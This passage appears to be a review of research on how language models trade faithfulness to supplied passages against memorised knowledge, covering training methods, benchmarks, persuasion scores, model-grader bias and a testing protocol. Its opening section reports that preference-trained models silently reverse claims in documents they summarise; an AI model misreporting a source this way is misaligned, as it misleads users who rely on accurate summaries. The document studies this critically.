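Preference training can also make a model less faithful to its sources. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other contradicted that claim. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model Tulu 3 70B summarised the documents it agreed with faithfully 4.2 percentage points more often than those it disagreed with. After general-purpose DPO, the gap was 31.2 points. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

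Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of harmful claims were marked as the rejected responses in the training pairs, and that the model generalised from these examples. Safety examples can't be the whole cause, because a training run without them still produced a gap of about 20 points. A model that silently corrects a claim misreports the source, even if the claim is false. It could avoid this by putting the correction in a separate note.

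### Rewarding true answers

Reinforcement learning can score a model's answer against the truth instead of the passage. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each question several times. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied GRPO in a game where the ideal balance between prior knowledge and new evidence is known. They trained small networks on 9 million text puzzles. In the game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but for some chests the rule has changed and only a hammer works. If 5% of chests have changed, the chance that a given chest is one of them rises to 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. Switching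 to the hammer is the better choice when that chance exceeds about 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the networks' probability of choosing the hammer was 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost the same as the probability that the rule had changed. After training, the figures were 10% and 77%. The networks had learned to switch less often after one failure, when it was too early, and more often after two, when switching was the better choice.

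This worked only when the networks already switched often enough for training to reward it. When at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training games were timely switches, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the networks ended up switching even less often. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch if about 35 of its groups were expected to contain a successful switch. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded.

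A language model that nearly always follows the passage may have the same problem, since it rarely tries its memorised answer and so rarely earns a reward for it. Knowledgeable-R1, from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), gets round this with three kinds of practice:

- The model answers the question without a passage.
- It answers the question with a passage.
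- The training program takes answers from the first kind and scores them as responses to the prompt with the passage.

All three methods reward correct answers. The third includes memorised answers in the comparison even if the model would seldom give them when it has a passage. It also reduces the penalty for a wrong memorised answer, to as little as 1% of its normal size, so that a few failures don't stop the model from answering from memory.

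The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on equal numbers of correct and altered passages. When the test passages contained several altered facts, its accuracy was 8% with ordinary prompting, 21% after supervised fine-tuning, 20% after ordinary GRPO and 37% after Knowledgeable-R1. With correct passages, the figures were 66%, 78%, 77% and 76%. Compared with the other two training methods, Knowledgeable-R1 was 16 or 17 points more accurate with altered passages and one or two points less accurate with correct ones. The researchers could close most such gaps by giving more weight to the second kind of practice.

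### Judging whether a rule applies

Training on demonstrations can make a model too likely to accept a false rule. Li, Liu and colleagues, who built FakeContext-Bench, designed J-ICL ("jurisdiction in-context learning") to prevent this. It pairs prompts in which a demonstrated rule applies with prompts in which it doesn't.

In one pair, the task is to count how many times a letter appears in a sentence. The first prompt specifies ordinary counting, and its demonstrations give the correct answers, 4, 4 and 1. The second describes a private proposal to add 1 to every count, and its demonstrations follow the proposal, giving 5, 5 and 2. But it also specifies that the proposal has not replaced the standard rule and that the answer should be an ordinary count. Both prompts end with the same question, and the correct answer is 6 in both.

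The objective is ordinary next-token prediction, applied only to the final answer. The model never receives a label for whether the rule applies. Training also includes ordinary demonstration tasks and pairs of prompts that present inapplicable rules in different ways.

The comparison included symbol tuning and MetaICL, an earlier method that trains a model on many tasks presented through demonstrations. The table shows the share of true answers on FakeContext-Bench.

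| Model | Original | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.1% | 21.3% | 8.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 6.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

Symbol tuning caused the largest loss, 14.95 points in Qwen3-8B, but raised that model's score on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning, by about 5 points. J-ICL improved true answers by an average of 9.20 points over the original models, and ICLEval scores by 5.84 points. But all four models still gave the false rule's answer more often than the true one.

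The two goals also conflicted when the researchers changed the mix of examples. Raising the share of training units with inapplicable rules from 40% to 60% increased Qwen3-4B's memorisation ratio on FakeContext-Bench from 27% to 35%, but lowered its ICLEval score from 73% to 63%, below the original model's 67%.

In the letter-counting example, the prompt states which rule governs the question. J-ICL therefore largely trains a model to read a rule's scope, which is easier than judging whether the rule is true. But some of what the model learned carried over to FakeContext-Bench, where the prompts only hint at the rule's status. When Li, Liu and colleagues reworded those hints in ways that did not appear in the training data, the trained Qwen3-8B still had a memorisation ratio 3 to 7 points higher than the original model's.

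### What faithfulness training costs

Training on one skill can damage others. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied text. The model's faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers rose from 0.43 to 0.82, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

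Shorter responses explained part of the drop. In a separate sample, the instruction score fell by 36.8% overall, but by only 22% among responses that stayed about the same length. Instruction tuning also reduced faithfulness. When the researchers first trained LLaMA-7B to be faithful and then tuned it on general instructions, its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

Training Vicuna on a mix of the two kinds of data avoided most of the loss, and the model scored 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.75 for following instructions. In a further step called RESET, this model wrote several responses to each prompt and was then trained on the ones with the best combined score. With only 2,000 such responses, the best version scored 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.77 for following instructions.

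In a newer study, training barely reduced models' ability to follow instructions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, used GRPO to teach models to answer when a passage contains the needed information and decline when it doesn't. When the passage contained the information, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining −1. When it didn't, declining earned 1 point and any answer −1.

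After this training, three models scored about 1 to 2 points higher on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Some other scores fell. Qwen3-4B dropped from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

One study measured whether the model followed a length limit, and the other measured the quality of its open-ended replies. The training method may matter too. Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna to imitate reference answers, which averaged six tokens in one data set, whereas GRPO reinforces responses the model wrote itself. The severe loss in the 2024 study is therefore avoidable, but anyone training for faithfulness should still test open-ended replies and general knowledge.

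### Discernment or a different threshold?

A model can reject more false passages simply by relying less on all passages. If it had become better at distinguishing true passages from false ones, it would reject more false passages while still using at least as many true ones to correct its own errors. Context-DPO always rewards the answer given in the passage, so its results are not evidence that a model has learned to make this distinction.

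Knowledgeable-R1 has stronger evidence. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy, with questions sorted by whether its unaided answer and the passage were right.

| Passages and training | Both right | Only memory right | Only passage right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several altered facts, GRPO | 93.2% | 46.5% | 72.2% | 10.4% |
| Several altered facts, Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 69.1% | 22.6% |
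| One altered fact, GRPO | 97.3% | 62.5% | 72.0% | 8.6% |
| One altered fact, Knowledgeable-R1 | 97.8% | 66.0% | 73.1% | 11.9% |

Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate discernment from a change of threshold. It treats each decision as a choice between two sources and assumes that the evidence for each follows a bell curve of the same width. Discernment is then

d′ = z(accuracy when only memory is right) + z(accuracy when only the passage is right)

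where z converts a percentage to a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. A change of threshold raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. With several altered facts, d′ is 0.50 for GRPO and 1.33 for Knowledgeable-R1. If training had only moved GRPO's threshold far enough to reach 79.6% in the second column, accuracy in the third would have fallen to about 37%, not 69.1%. With one altered fact, d′ rises only from 0.90 to 1.03.

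Some of the larger gain probably comes from better recall. Accuracy more than doubled on questions where both sources had been wrong, and choosing better between two wrong answers can't explain that. Practice without passages may have helped the model retrieve facts it had missed before.

The model may also have learned to recognise the altered passages by their style, because the training and test passages came from the same benchmark. Knowledgeable-R1 still beat GRPO on false passages when 99% of its training passages were correct, so its advantage doesn't depend on an even mix of correct and false passages. But the model could still have learned the style of the false passages from the remaining 1%.

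Zhang and colleagues show how misleading such clues can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answerable questions that need several facts and unanswerable ones that need a single fact. When the test questions followed the same pattern, the model got 82% of the answerable questions right and declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. When the pattern was reversed, those figures fell to 32% and 37%. The model had apparently learned which type of question to answer rather than how to check the passage. When each training question came with both an adequate and an inadequate passage, the model scored between 76% and 86% on all four groups of questions.

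J-ICL improved scores on both FakeContext-Bench and ICLEval, which simply relying more on memory would not do. But the two tests look very different, so a model might be responding to their format. A better test would pair each question with a true and a false document in the same style, using a source and subjects that did not appear in training.

The closest result for Knowledgeable-R1 comes from two question sets it was not trained on. Compared with GRPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 3.6 points on the first set and 0.3 on the second. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 4.2 points on the first and lost 1.9 on the second. The passages supplied with these questions mix useful text with irrelevant text, rather than true claims with false ones, so the gains don't show that a model trained this way can recognise a false document from a new source.

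## How is the trade-off measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Tests of the trade-off differ in how researchers write the passages, which answer they count as correct, and who or what grades the responses. Each of these choices can change a model's score, and sometimes which of two models scores higher.

### Five kinds of test

Entity substitution is the easiest way to create a conflict. NQ-Swap applies it to Wikipedia passages paired with questions that people typed into Google. Because the context answer is known exactly, simple software can score the responses. But the altered passages may be less coherent, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason Longpre and colleagues found such heavy reliance on memory.

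Passages that a language model writes to support a wrong answer read more smoothly than passages made by replacing names, but they are also more one-sided than most web pages. ConFiQA, the test set behind Context-DPO, combines the two methods. Bi and colleagues generated passages from true facts and then replaced some of the names, so false statements appear among accurate ones. Questions in one part of the test require a single fact. Questions in the other two parts require several, with one fact altered in one part and more than one in the other.

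Some tests use invented worlds, such as the fictional legal code in CL-bench, for which the model has no memorised answers. These tests are a control for the others because they show whether a model can apply new material at all.

Tests that use real updates to facts are more realistic but hard to maintain, because a later model may have learned the updates in training, leaving no conflict to test.

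Long-form tests require a summary or an explanation instead of a name. In Google's *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if it fulfils the request and the document supports every claim in the response. The first condition excludes replies too vague to contain anything to check. The second is strict in the same way as CL-bench's marking, since one unsupported claim fails the whole response.

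Tao, Hiatt and colleagues instead measured how much of each answer came from the context in *Lost-in-the-Later*. Across several models and three languages, the share was only about 50% to 76%, even when the context agreed with what the models knew. Models tended to overlook information later in the context, and reasoning models used the context less than other models did. The share doesn't show whether the rest of an answer was accurate background knowledge or made up.

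### The main benchmarks

Some benchmarks combine tasks that call for different kinds of response. *FaithEval*, by Ming and colleagues (2024), includes passages that lack the answer, passages that contradict each other and passages that contradict common sense, for example by stating that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), models are expected to answer "unknown" for the first kind, "conflict" for the second and the passage's false answer for the third.

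A FaithEval score therefore means little without a list of the tasks it covers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal and other professional work, uses only the first two tasks, which contain 3,900 of the 4,992 items. A model that scored 90% on each of those tasks and 40% on the third would score 90% in that report but 79% on the full set.

| Benchmark | Task | Source that should win | Measure | Recent result |
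|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Answer a question from a passage with a substituted name | Passage | Answers that match the new name | Llama-3-70B: 52%, or 80% with context-aware decoding (2024) |
| ConFiQA | Answer from a passage with altered facts | Passage | Answers that match the altered facts | Qwen3.6-27B: 54% on a subset (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) |
| FaithEval | Handle missing, inconsistent or false information | Passage | Expected response for each task | Models often fell back on common sense when the passage was false (*HalluLens* (2025)) |
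| PFaithBench | Answer or decline, depending on the passage | Passage | Both responses to a question right | Qwen3.5-9B: 64% (2026) |
| FACTS Grounding | Write a long response from a document | Document | Responses with full support that fulfil the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 74% (2025) |
| DRUID | Judge a real claim from web evidence | Evidence | Verdicts that match the evidence | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with multi-agent checking: 74% (Hagström and colleagues, 2025) |
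| CL-bench | Apply new rules and facts | Context | Tasks with every requirement met | GPT-5.1 with a checking procedure: 28% (2026) |
| ClashEval | Answer with a correct or altered document | Whichever is right | Accuracy for each kind of document | GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of cases where only its own answer was right (2024) |
| FakeContext-Bench | Answer about reality after examples of a false rule | Memory | Memorisation ratio | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55% (2026) |

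None of these results comes from a GPT-6 model. The rows also can't be compared with each other, because 74% on one test may be harder to reach than 90% on another.

The FACTS figure comes from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which also tests factual recall without documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall (76% against 63%) but lower on grounding (69% against 74%). A model can therefore recall more facts yet stick less closely to a document. The grounding test doesn't show whether one change caused the other, because its documents seldom need to contradict what the model learned in training.

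### Why a one-sided score misleads

Suppose a test has 100 true documents, each paired with a question the model being tested would get wrong from memory, and 100 false documents, each paired with a question it would get right from memory. One model always follows the document, one never does, and a third answers 80 questions of each kind correctly.

| Model | Right with true documents | Right with false documents | Gave the document's answer | Right overall |
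|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Never follows | 0 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Discerning | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80% |

(The 50% for the discerning model assumes that it gave the document's answer in all 20 of its mistakes on false documents.)

The first model scores highest on a faithfulness test, the second on a test of resistance to misinformation, and the third only on overall accuracy. But overall accuracy depends on the mix of true and false documents. If 95% of the documents were true, the model that always follows them would be right 95% of the time, while the discerning one would still be right only 80% of the time. A developer needs both of the first two columns to work out which model suits a particular collection of documents.

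Real models show the same pattern when the choice is between answering and declining. In PFaithBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version of the passage that lacks a key fact. The prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the passage. The table shows three of the 39 model versions they tested.

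| Model | Answered correctly when it could | Declined when it should | Both right for the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 81% | 43% | 34% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38% | 88% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 78% | 83% | 64% |

Of the 39 models, Qwen3.6-27B would rank first on a benchmark with only adequate passages, and Olmo-3-7B would rank first on one with only inadequate passages. Yet each model handled only about a third of the pairs correctly.

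Most of the models answered too often, partly because they supplied the missing fact from memory. Within most families, the larger models did this more. The benchmark counts these answers as errors even when they are true.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting answers misses changes that are too small to alter the model's top choice. Kevin Du and colleagues defined two finer measures in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. The persuasion score shows how much one context changes the probabilities of all possible answers to a question:

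persuasion of a context = sum over answers of P(answer | context, question) × ln[P(answer | context, question) ÷ P(answer | question)]

A score of 0 means that the context changed nothing. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

susceptibility = sum over contexts of P(context) × persuasion of that context

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to each of two towns, A and B, being the capital of a small district. If the prompt includes a sentence naming B as the capital, B's probability rises to 90%. The sentence's persuasion score is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.37. A sentence naming A raises A's probability to 90% and has the same score. If the two sentences are equally likely, the model's susceptibility on this question is also 0.37.

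Now suppose the model gives Warsaw 90% and London 10% as the capital of Poland. A sentence that names London changes this to 85% and 15%, and one that names Warsaw changes it to 95% and 5%. The persuasion scores are 0.012 and 0.017, so susceptibility is about 0.014. Added sentences change the model's answers much less for Poland than for the district, as one would expect for a familiar subject. In a detailed analysis of one Pythia model, Du and colleagues found lower susceptibility for subjects more common in its training data.

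The example also reveals a weakness. The true sentence about Warsaw scores higher than the false one about London, because the formula counts any change, including a gain in confidence in the original answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this with a targeted score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the targeted score is

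P(target | context, question) − P(target | question)

With London as the target, the false sentence scores +0.05 and the true one −0.05. A more general version accounts for how similar the answers are. For instance, if the target is a five-star film rating, moving from one star to four counts as most of the change from one star to five.

These scores complement a count of answers but can't replace it. When Du and colleagues compared contexts the model followed with contexts it didn't, the ones it followed had clearly higher persuasion scores for only 59% of topics when the questions were open, and 34% when they were yes-or-no. Du and colleagues also approximated each answer by its first token, which can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi". Computing the scores, like context-aware decoding, requires probabilities that many online services don't return.

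### Errors in the test itself

A test of conflicts between pretrained knowledge and the prompt needs facts that the model has learned. For the simplest part of their benchmark, Hagström and colleagues chose facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, then checked that every other model had learned at least 70% of them. For some models, up to 30% of the prompts meant to create a conflict may therefore have contradicted only a guess. Choosing separate questions for each model avoids this, but it leaves a weak model mostly with famous facts. Those are harder to override, so the model may seem more resistant to new information than it is. Comparisons between models should use the questions that all of them can answer.

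The false answer should also be plausible. If the prompt names a volcano as the author of a novel, a model may reject that answer because volcanoes can't write, even if it never learned who wrote the novel.

Software that searches for a name can also misclassify answers, and it is most likely to misclassify the most helpful ones. For example, a model might answer, "The text names London, but the capital of Poland is Warsaw". A program that looks for "London" anywhere counts this as following the context, one that looks for "Warsaw" counts it as relying on memory, and one that requires an exact match counts it as neither.

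A single question format isn't enough either. In the experiments described earlier, switching between "Of course" and a plain question changed some results by up to 95 percentage points. Persuasion and susceptibility scores barely differed between two forms of a yes-or-no question but varied a lot between a direct question and an unfinished sentence.

### Artificial passages and retrieved ones

Even a carefully built passage may not resemble what a search returns. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two artificial test sets with DRUID, a set of real search results for 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing, and had two people label whether each piece of evidence was relevant and what it implied about the claim. About half of the retrieved evidence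 took no clear position or wasn't enough to settle the claim, whereas artificial passages nearly always settle it.

They then asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B whether each claim was true, with and without the evidence. To compare questions fairly, they scaled each change in probability by the room available:

if the probability rose: (P with evidence − P without) ÷ (1 − P without)

if it fell: (P with evidence − P without) ÷ P without

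A rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.5 because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%. The final score is the average of the changes for "true", "false" and "none", with a change counted as positive if the evidence supports it. It ranges from −1 to 1.

On the artificial sets, the models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often moved them toward accepting the claim. On DRUID, this was rare. No single feature of the real evidence, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, was a good predictor of how much the models used it. Both models responded more to refuting evidence from fact-checking sites, perhaps because those pages address the claim directly.

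Conflicts were also less common in DRUID, though the researchers' description of them as "rare" seems too strong. The verdicts Llama gave without seeing any evidence contradicted 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact, one of the artificial sets. The study covers only two fairly small models and one task, so it is better evidence that artificial tests can mislead than of how models treat retrieved text in general.

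The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about whether instruction tuning helps. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Hagström and colleagues tested, instruction tuning correlated positively with how well models used conflicting evidence in DRUID (0.40) but negatively with how well they used conflicting statements in CounterFact (−0.36). The difference may arise because much of DRUID's conflicting evidence is insufficient, so the right response is "none", which instruction-tuned models are probably better at giving.

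### Bias in model graders

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade free-form answers against an answer key, which may contradict the model's parametric knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders on questions from four data sets. They replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one, then gave the grader a response that matched either the original key or the new one. The grader only had to decide whether the response matched the key it was given.

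In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the altered answer key had "Bing Russell" instead of Shere Khan. The response also named Bing Russell, so it should have passed. The grader judged the key to be wrong and failed the response.

The table shows how often four graders made the right decision when the new key was a random answer of the same type.

| Grader | Science questions: original key | Altered key | Questions about people and works (PopQA): original key | Altered key |
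|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four data sets, so model graders don't inevitably have this problem, but size alone didn't solve it. Plausible wrong keys usually caused smaller losses than random ones. When the altered key matched the grader's own answer, the loss almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the grader's pretrained knowledge caused the loss, rather than difficulty with the task.

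Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key reduced its loss on science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it helped when the wrong key was plausible.

This bias can badly distort a test of context-following, because the answer key is often deliberately false. On PopQA, GPT-4o accepted only 43% of responses that matched a randomly altered key, while GPT-5 accepted 99%. If a model followed the passage in 90 out of 100 such cases, GPT-4o would mark about 39 correct and GPT-5 about 89.

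In the recent ConFiQA result in the benchmark table, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 90% with the original passages to 54% with the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues used a model to mark the responses, so some of that gap may be grading error. Marking a sample by hand would show how much.

Graders of long responses must check many claims against a document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the two FACTS graders with human ratings of 320 responses. The human raters had judged about 79% of the responses to be fully supported. The published precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the unsupported responses and GPT-5 about a third. GPT-5 also failed 27% of the supported ones. The average of the two graders' scores for this set would have been 70%, compared with 79% from the human raters. The FACTS leaderboard may still rank models sensibly, but its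 scores do not equal the share of responses that a careful reader would approve.

### A protocol for testing the trade-off

A more trustworthy test would go through these steps:

1. Check memory first. Ask every question without a document, in several wordings, and record both the answer and how consistent it is. Set aside the questions where the model has no stable answer, and report how many there were.
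2. Test both directions. Include questions where memory is wrong and the document is right, and questions where it is the other way round. Write the true and false documents in the same style and at the same length, and add irrelevant documents and ones that lack the answer.
3. State which source should win. Run the same items with an instruction to use the document, an instruction to give the true answer and no instruction at all.
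4. Vary the wording of the question and the claim, and the position of the claim in the document. Report the range of results as well as the average.
5. Report all outcomes. Count memorised answers, context answers, answers that give both, refusals and everything else separately, and note whether the model told the user about the conflict.
6. Test the grader with deliberately false answer keys, and have people mark a sample of the real responses.
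7. Use enough questions. With 100 of each kind, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it can't reliably separate two models that differ by 5.
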